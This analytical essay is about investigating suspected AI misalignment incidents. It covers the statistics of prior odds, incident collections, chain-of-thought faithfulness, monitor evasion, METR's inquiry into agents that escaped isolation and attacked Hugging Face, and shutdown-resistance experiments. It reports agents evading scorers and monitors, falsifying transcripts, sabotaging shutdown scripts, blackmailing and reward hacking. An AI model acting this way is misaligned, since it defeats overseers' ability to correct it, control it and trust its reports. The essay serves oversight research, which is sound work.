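*If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators who lack decisive proof to collect lines of evidence that don't share the same weaknesses. An agent's report and its later apology are a weak combination because the same memory gap can distort both. It would be more useful to test whether the agent also switches off a logging tool that doesn't slow it down, since a memory gap is less likely to distort that result.

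### Where the prior odds come from

The prior odds affect the answer as much as the evidence does. This table repeats the logging example with different starting points:

| Prior odds of evasion | Second ratio is 10 | Second ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 86% | 55% |
| 1 to 50 | 55% | 19% |
| 1 to 500 | 11% | 2% |

Two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the incident if they start from different odds. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 50 on evasion needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 450 to become 90% sure of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls sceptical priors reasonable and predicts that they will make a true case of misalignment especially hard to prove.

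The most obvious source of prior odds is a record of similar incidents, such as Google DeepMind's finding that most of its flagged incidents came from misunderstood instructions. A count of how often a behaviour occurs is less useful because it doesn't show why the behaviour occurred. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The behaviour therefore had a rate of 8% in a deliberately permissive test, but the rate of any particular motive is unknown because the 10 runs could have had one cause or several.

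Theory is another source, and it suggests higher figures. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, used instrumental convergence to argue that a very wide variety of goals would give an advanced AI system reason to perform well in training and hide what it wants, if doing so is a good way to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming in this way at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with standard methods. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, also gave about 25%, for the first AI systems able to make top human experts obsolete.

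Neither figure can serve directly as the prior odds for an incident. Both concern systems more advanced than most of the agents in the incident records, and both are estimates of the probability that a model is a schemer, not that scheming caused a particular event. A scheming model would still misread files and forget instructions, and a careful one would avoid most actions that could get it caught. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model is a schemer, that scheming would cause 5% of a schemer's incidents, and that schemers have incidents as often as other models do. Scheming would then cause 1.25% of incidents, or odds of roughly 1 to 80. Someone who takes the theoretical argument seriously can therefore start an investigation with odds close to a sceptic's.

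The two would disagree more about what to do after a confirmed case. If investigators establish that a model schemed once, the 25% rises to nearly 100% for that model, and the prior odds for its later incidents rise about fourfold.

### Ten cases with benign explanations

The main evidence for sceptical priors is the list of ten alarming behaviours in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. In most of them, the model misread the situation or had conflicting instructions. For example, Claude models twice seem to have mistaken a test for an attack on them.

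The ten are not a fair sample, because they were picked to support the post's argument and the post gives no count of investigations that ended differently. Three of the explanations also come from Anthropic's own reports on its models.

Even a fair sample of ten would be too small to justify odds of 1 to 50. If one alarming case in ten were due to misalignment, ten cases chosen at random would all turn out benign about 35% of the time. If the rate were one in four, this would still happen about 6% of the time. So the list is good evidence against assuming that most alarming behaviour is misaligned, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 10%.

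Some explanations are also only partly benign, such as Claude Mythos Preview being overzealous about finishing its task. In another case, models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Removing one instruction from the prompt cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so the instruction clearly mattered, but the remaining rate is still high.

The Mythos case should be counted differently depending on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the model secretly pursues its own goals, overzealous work is a mundane cause. But some overzealous work supports the broader hypothesis that the model knowingly gets around safeguards, which should also have higher prior odds. Investigators need to define the hypothesis before they choose a number. Otherwise, they may combine a low prior for the narrow hypothesis with evidence for the broad one.

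A closer look has also failed to produce a benign explanation in some cases. In the worst of AISI's 10 runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. After investigating further, AISI (2026) treated alignment failures as one contributing cause, alongside weaknesses in its own test environment.

### Why alarming cases reach the public

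People share AI incidents because they look alarming. In another invented example, a company's agents fail 10 times in a year through evasion and 10,000 times through mundane causes. Half of the evasions look sinister in a screenshot, but only 1% of the mundane failures do. Users post every sinister-looking case, so the public sees 5 evasions and 100 mundane failures.

A sinister appearance is strong evidence here, with a likelihood ratio of 50 that raises the odds of evasion from 1:1,000 to 1:20. Yet about 95% of the cases the public sees are mundane, because mundane failures are so much more common.

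This selection also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. An investigator might use the odds among published cases, 1 to 20, as the prior odds, then multiply by 50 because the new case looks sinister, and get 50 to 20, or 71%. But every published case looks sinister, so the prior odds already include that evidence and the right answer is still about 5%.

Selection can also hide evasion, since a model that conceals its actions successfully leaves its user with nothing to post.

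### 698 incidents from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has built a collection of this kind. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts of real conversations and agent sessions, not just opinions about AI. They then narrowed the collection in stages:

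| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast AI model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

An incident scored 5 if there was clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and a mundane explanation was less plausible, but the case had some weakness, such as partial evidence or a minor act. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing score. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. On a test set of 52 posts, Opus agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

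The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

The label "scheming-related" is broader than scheming because it covers behaviour that is misaligned or covert, and not necessarily both. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think some of their cases, particularly of deception, amount to scheming, but they find it hard to be sure about any single one. In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched it and then insisted that the user had written the message. Claude may have forged the permission and then lied about it. But a model that had confused its own text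 with the user's would have acted in the same way, so the transcript alone gives a likelihood ratio not far from 1 between the two explanations.

The number of incidents grew from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts flagged as possibly relevant grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI misbehaviour can't easily explain the whole rise. But OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents, also came out during this period, as did several models built for long independent tasks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents, more capable models or better reporting could explain the increase as well as a greater tendency to scheme could.

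The monthly count fell by half after March and then nearly doubled. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the centre's figures, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. If the method stayed the same, swings this large suggest that product launches, usage or posting habits drive much of the count.

We can't get a rate of scheming from the study either. The 698 incidents are 0.4% of the flagged posts, but those posts are not a sample of how people use AI. To calculate a rate, we would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which only the developers can estimate. Anthropic's scans of its own transcripts are one way to do this. The centre's figures also depend on who posts. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026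 cases, and that an incident enters the database only if somebody notices it, thinks it matters and posts it on X.

Other collections give very different totals. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, while the centre counted 464 in June and July alone. The OECD's monitor works from news stories, and one of its entries, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is for a story about the centre's July count. A reader who added the OECD's entries to the centre's count would be counting both the July incidents and the news about them.

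The study is most useful as proof that certain behaviours, such as an agent raising its own permissions, occur outside laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about their causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the most harmful incidents were hard to attribute to scheming. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity was supposed to clear a cache but erased the user's entire D: drive, apparently because it misinterpreted the request.

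The scoring instructions already required a judgement that mundane explanations were less plausible, so citing the scores or the 698 incidents as evidence for that judgement would be circular. An investigator who finds a new incident in the collection should estimate the likelihood ratios from the transcript.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Investigators who suspect evasion usually look for signs of concealment, such as altered logs or a false report. If they find none, how much that should lower the odds of evasion depends on how likely they were to find such signs if there were any.

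In the logging example, the odds of evasion against a mundane cause were 60 to 50, which is a 55% probability of evasion. This calculation assumes that an innocent agent never shows signs of concealment. If a search for those signs would catch 80% of evasive agents, a clean result has a probability of 0.2 under evasion and 1 under a mundane cause, so the odds fall to 12 to 50 and the probability of evasion to 19%. If the search would catch only 10%, a clean result tells investigators almost nothing, because the odds fall only to 54 to 50 and the probability to 52%.

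Investigators therefore need to establish the catch rate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends updating very little on a negative result unless there is good reason to think the test would have detected the trait in a model that had it. The best reason is a result from a positive control, a model known to have the trait. Investigators could train or instruct a model to hide its actions, run the same search on it, and measure how often the search catches it. This gives only a rough estimate, because a model that learned concealment on its own may be better at it.

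Finding no traces of scheming in a model's reasoning text is stronger evidence against scheming if developers did not train the model to make that text look harmless. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that the reasoning text of reasoning models contains no such traces in ordinary training environments. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was not trained to make its reasoning look harmless, so if it had been scheming, it would have had less reason to keep this out of the text.

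A search that finds nothing may be weaker evidence when the model is newer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A catch rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's, and investigators who relied on it would give a clean search too much weight.

### Leaving room for an unlisted explanation

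The 55% figure is right only if evasion and the listed mundane causes are the only possibilities, and past investigations give little reason to be confident of that. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 search results containing fake defamatory claims about the company, the model made up different results. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the claims for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and was ignoring them as it was trained to do. Deception to protect its developer had seemed a natural explanation, but few people would have listed this one beforehand.

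One remedy is to add a row for "something else". It needs a prior, which might reflect how often earlier investigations ended with an explanation nobody had proposed at the start. It also needs a probability for each piece of evidence, which is harder, because an unknown explanation makes no definite predictions. A moderate value such as 0.3 is a reasonable placeholder. With a prior weight of 5 for the unlisted explanation, the logging example becomes:

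| Explanation | Prior weight | Does it again | Leaves it out | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate evasion | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Listed mundane causes | 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Something else | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 45% |

The odds of evasion against the listed mundane causes are still 60 to 50, but the probability of evasion has dropped from 55% to 30%. "Something else" has risen from 9% to become the most likely explanation. This happened because neither evasion nor the mundane causes account for the evidence well, since evasion was rare to begin with and the mundane causes predicted the evidence badly.

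The 45% depends too heavily on the placeholder values to be reported as a finding. It is better treated as a sign that the list of explanations is probably incomplete. The sensible next step is to look for a new explanation in more of the agent's runs, then test it on evidence other than the runs that suggested it.

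## What transcripts and a model's own account can show

To look for a new explanation in more of an agent's runs, investigators mostly read transcripts. A transcript is the saved record of a run, and it usually contains the model's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. Investigators can also question the model afterwards or, if they have the network itself, examine its internal activity. When several agents took part, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds the messages they sent one another to these sources of evidence.

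### Action logs

An action log shows what an agent did, regardless of what the agent wrote about it, so it is the best check on the other sources. It is less useful for working out why the agent did it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight. Such monitoring works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but deleting a file or borrowing a password often isn't.

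AISI measured how much a monitoring program can miss when it checks a model's actions but not its reasoning. It had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated test environment. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs. When it tried to escape the least protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

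An investigator who already knows about an escape has an easier job than that monitor. But anyone who searches the logs for similar cases, to find out whether the escape was a one-off, has the same job as the monitor and may miss as many cases.

### How often reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as the user's own opinion or a clue in the metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it, as a faithful account would.

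Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models in 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated it on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with helpful or harmful hints.

| Test | Model | How often the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
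| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, lowest of 12 | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest of 12 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | DeepSeek-R1 | Under 2% |

A model's training and family predicted its score better than its size did. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for a higher score, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Reward hacking may therefore go unmentioned in a model's reasoning, even when it fully explains an incident.

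The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three classification methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on the user's opinion, two of those methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 25% and 90% is too large to come from the classification method alone.

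These rates work like the catch rate in a search for concealment. Suppose a hidden motive and a mundane cause are equally likely, and the model's reasoning never mentions the motive. If models mention such a motive 25% of the time when it drives them, the omission lowers its probability from 50% to 43%. If they mention it 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%, and if they mention it 2% of the time, the probability barely changes. Nobody knows the rate for a real incident, because these experiments used hints on exam questions and puzzles.

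### Why investigators still start with the reasoning

Taylor and colleagues nevertheless call the chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors currently have. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many others, describes it as imperfect and possibly fragile but worth preserving. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly better at mentioning the cues that influence them than models without reasoning training.

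Exam questions may also understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals, because a model can take a hint without writing anything down but would find it hard to carry out a plan that runs for hours without notes. This advantage is shrinking. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out a topic when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some changes that make models harder to monitor are happening faster than they had expected.

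The reasoning in transcripts helped to explain an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the models mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had earlier given the more obvious explanation, that they wanted the answers to their test.

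An action log alone would have fitted well with the explanation that the agents meant to steal answers. Their reasoning suggested a different motive, and the order of events supported it, because the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate, days before most of them joined the attack. Reasoning text is most useful as a source of explanations that investigators can check against other evidence.

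### When a stated belief is good evidence

The agents wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had not switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and some risked failing their own tasks to help. This effort would have made little sense unless they were acting on that belief.

Another statement has much less evidence to support it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that only about half a dozen of the 1,200 agents considered alerting a human, and that none did. One of them reasoned that there was no user to notify. Cotra pointed out that the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email. The agent may have overlooked this, or it may have written an excuse.

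The first belief explains disadvantageous actions that would otherwise be puzzling, while the second explains only why an agent did nothing, which many other things could explain equally well. When a model writes that it thought a situation was fake or an action was permitted, investigators should therefore look for something it did that made sense only if it believed this. A sentence that appears just before a forbidden action and affects nothing else could be a rationalisation.

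### Asking the model afterwards

A model's answers to questions after an incident are weaker evidence than reasoning it wrote at the time. A model that no longer has the text of its run can only guess, and even one that has the text is in much the same position as any other reader and may offer a plausible interpretation instead of a memory. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" was an answer of this kind, given after Lemkin had pressed it.

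In Young's results, a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An explanation addressed to a user is more like a final answer than like private reasoning, so it may leave out just as much.

Follow-up questions, which Anthropic also used with Claude after its 2026 incidents, can still suggest leads. Investigators could ask them of several fresh copies of the model and vary the wording. If a model agrees both when asked whether it was confused and when asked whether it was reckless, neither answer is strong evidence. Some developers hope to train models to confess more reliably. Taylor and colleagues describe most work of this kind as early-stage and note that honesty learned in training may not carry over to real use.

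### Readings of internal activity

Anyone with access to the network itself can examine its internal workings as well as its text. The simplest common tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a concept, such as deception, from the numbers inside a model as it runs. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have started to use probes in some products. More advanced methods are still experimental, and Taylor and colleagues consider them too immature for most safety-critical decisions.

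A probe can detect that a model represented the idea "this is a test", but the model may not have acted on that idea. To show that the idea affected the model's behaviour, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changed. This requires access to the model, which outside investigators often don't have.

These methods may become more important if future models reason entirely in internal states instead of text. According to AISI, experts disagree about whether this will happen. If it does, investigators will lose written reasoning, which is their best source of hypotheses, and will have to depend on these methods, which are less developed than their other sources.

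### Whether there is one motive to find

The evidence suggests that this discussion has so far been too simple in assuming that a model has a motive and that the difficulty lies in reading it. Young interprets the gap between reasoning and answers as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, an investigator who read only the answers would describe the model's reasons very differently from one who read only the reasoning.

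An agent can also state a judgement in its transcript and then act against it. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, then joined it. Yet an objection did stop a milder action during the same episode. Cotra told Patel that one agent suggested emailing researchers to ask politely for access to their data, but complied when a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

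The agents may have learned both a rule against manipulating people and a stronger habit of helping other agents, without learning to reconcile the two. We therefore don't need to treat either their moral objection or the attack as showing what they "really" wanted. In practice, it would be a mistake to treat a model's statement that "this is wrong" as a prediction that it won't do it.

When many copies act together, their motives can differ. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Cotra said that some wanted information about the scorer, while others gave no particular reason except that taking part might help the group. She also thinks training had directly rewarded some of the behaviours involved, such as communicating through unauthorised channels, but could not have rewarded the whole plan. An incident like this can therefore combine trained habits with new planning, and the mix may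 vary between agents.

Even if a model has no single motive, investigators can still ask which considerations affected its behaviour and how strongly.

### Gaps in the record

All of this depends on having the right transcripts, and the investigators at OpenAI didn't have them at first. Their early set covered roughly 30% of the agents that had used the main message board, Cotra told Patel. They discovered this by picking messages at random and trying to find the run each one came from. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, and the same check suggested that it covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Without that check, the investigators might have described part of the incident as if it were all of it.

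Most of the transcripts still had small pieces missing. Some seem to have stopped early, and a large group of agents ended at the same moment on 12 July for reasons METR never learned. Other gaps came from resets of the agents' isolated computers, which erased recent parts of the transcript along with the agent's memory of them. The files also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed the order and tested their method against 20 actions with known times.

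Gaps like these may not be random. Agents sometimes crashed their own runs during risky experiments, so the missing parts could contain more unusual behaviour than the rest. Losing the last minutes before a crash would matter more than losing 5% of ordinary activity.

Investigators also can't replay an incident that involved a live service. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, and sending them back in would have been another attack. Investigators who build a simulation have to guess how the real service would have responded to actions the agents didn't take, and a model may detect that it is in a simulation.

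Finally, an agent with enough access may be able to change the evidence about itself. METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of its transcripts. These changes were small tests that were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Records that the agent could not reach are therefore especially valuable. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, which gives investigators a second account of the attack from outside OpenAI.

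### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation is the clearest public example of how the access outsiders get limits what they can conclude. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

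The agreement allowed the investigators to ask seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident.

The agreed scope did not allow the investigators to assess whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone drawing an alignment lesson most needs to answer these questions. The agreed period also ended on 13 July, before agents gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

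OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. One marked deletion concerns how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

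The investigators couldn't rerun the main model under different conditions. It accounted for about 95% of the agents, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Cotra suspects that the impossibility of the tasks did more to provoke the behaviour than their focus on hacking did, but told Patel that settling this would require trying the main model on other impossible tasks.

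### AI analysts with a point of view

Three people had six days to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). They could not read that much themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

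More worryingly, Sol's reports often took the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, the reply was that the first might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the submission.

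METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore portray the agents too charitably, or may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were. Sol had also taken part in the incident, supplying about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but Cotra told Patel that their method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that hid the worst material.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message board's existence doesn't depend on Sol's judgement, since the messages survive. But the finding that only half a dozen agents thought of alerting a human relies on Sol's judgement in an automated search of very long texts. Another of METR's searches missed cases that the investigators knew about, so the true number could be higher. AISI notes that companies typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, so a tendency to sympathise with the agent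 under review could also weaken everyday monitoring.

A model from another developer might have different biases, and people could read a random sample of whole transcripts to estimate how often an AI analyst makes mistakes. The investigators checked parts of Sol's work by hand, but found this hard because short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text.

### The dispute over the terms

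Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. They objected that the company under investigation had chosen the dates, approved the questions and held the right to redact. Some said nobody in another industry would call such an investigation independent, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access after the next incident. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested publicly, if they could not see how the agents' cooperation had begun.

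The investigators partly conceded the point about goodwill. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and credit OpenAI with being forthcoming. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied the larger set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the first. As Platformer observed, OpenAI did not have to make this level of detail public.

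The published findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI did not use its right to redact to hide the main findings. The restricted questions are a more serious problem, because a reader can see where METR marked a deletion but may not notice that the investigation never looked for a wider pattern. The investigation's account of what the agents did and wrote during those days deserves considerable trust, subject to the problems with Sol, but it is much less useful for explaining why training produced such agents.

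### What METR had asked for

METR had proposed a more ambitious plan in July, shortly before this investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

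The plan has two parts. The first covers the behaviour itself, including the conditions, the safeguards in place, the agents' reasoning, any deception or collusion, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers root causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

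| METR's proposal in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
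| Test whether the agents would do worse things | Outside the scope |
| Assess the planned remedies | Outside the scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested retraining the model without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of the narrower kind, and it answered most of the questions in the first part of the plan and almost none in the second.

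### What companies must report

Cotra told Patel that there is no standard or mandatory process for tracking and reporting such incidents. This is broadly right for the industry but overlooks some narrower duties. California's SB 53 requires some developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include transcripts or explain the cause, and it is exempt from public records requests.

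It is debatable whether the Hugging Face incident meets the law's definition of deception against a developer, because the agents wrote mostly about fooling an automated scorer and seldom about fooling people. The reporting deadline may arrive long before a proper investigation settles such a question.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Under its rules for high-risk systems, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, but the Act doesn't give outside researchers their own right to read the transcripts or run the model.

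## Testing motives by changing the situation

METR could not rerun the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators who have the model and can rebuild its situation can run a counterfactual test. They change one feature of the situation, run the model many times and see whether its behaviour changes. These tests have settled some arguments about motive but started others, because two explanations often predict the same change.

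### How the test works

Investigators first write down what each explanation predicts. For the agent that deleted its monitoring code, making the monitor fast should nearly end the deletions if the motive was speed, but change little if the motive was to escape monitoring. The investigators then make the monitor fast, keep everything else the same, and compare the deletion rates before and after.

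They need many runs because a model can act differently each time. Suppose the agent deletes the slow monitor in 40 of 100 runs and the fast one in 10 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p is the share of runs with a deletion and n is the number of runs. The result is 30 percentage points, give or take 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If a behaviour never appears in n runs, its true rate is probably below 3/n. That limit is about 15% for 20 runs and about 0.3% for 1,000.

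These tests are possible only if somebody kept the right records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and copies of the agent's files as the minimum, and suggests that a language model could imitate the replies of any live service the agent used. Investigators can also resample a long run, restarting the model from different points to find the step after which the bad action became likely. Anthropic did this with its own 2026 incidents.

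### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, Palisade warned the model that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 disabled or altered the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. This behaviour could reflect an instinct for survival, or an attempt to follow Palisade's instruction to finish the problems, which o3 could not do with the computer off.

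Google DeepMind built a similar test to separate these explanations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had advance warning of the shutdown but failed to comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers then changed the instructions and the timing, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
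| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe and replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as a failure unless the model immediately asked for the next problem, so not all of the 93% of runs that failed in the first row were sabotage. Gemini often only tried to submit its answers early or save its results. But it sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script even with advance warning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

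If these models had a strong drive to survive, the threat to wipe them should have produced some resistance. However, besides setting a priority, the clearer prompt told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes stopped, believing that stopping was how to accept a shutdown. The researchers also added the threat only after compliance had reached 100%. A weak wish to survive would be easier to detect in the version with 84% compliance, where the instruction was less clear and the threat could more easily have lowered the rate.

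Palisade came closer to this when it warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown. All of them resisted substantially more often. This is the best evidence in the dispute for a survival motive, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, so they may have been playing a part.

Clearer instructions also worked less well for Palisade. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs, although Palisade had told it to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own test and found them less effective than the ones DeepMind had written. In Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction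 when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The 97% is the highest rate, not an average, but it shows that forbidding interference doesn't stop it in every model.

An independent tester suspected that the models were acting as if an automatic grader would score them at the end, as in their training. The tester rewrote the instructions as scoring rules. A model would earn points for the task, but after notice of a shutdown it could earn them only by letting the shutdown happen. Interference fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. One prompt was based on the theory that the instructions were unclear, and the other on the theory that training had left a habit of chasing scores. Both nearly eliminated the interference, so the success of either prompt doesn't show that its theory is right.

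### When an instruction outweighs a motive

The two commenters who disagreed about narrow and general instrumental convergence were arguing over these results. One thought that a motive still counts as a motive if an instruction can override it. The other, one of the researchers, replied that obedience and a wish to finish the current task were enough to explain what the models did. The experiment can't distinguish between the two views because, even when the shutdown came after the task, the models had a direct instruction to shut down, which would also have overridden such a motive. A better test would give the model no task and no instruction about shutdown, and let it choose whether to keep running.

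### Protecting another model

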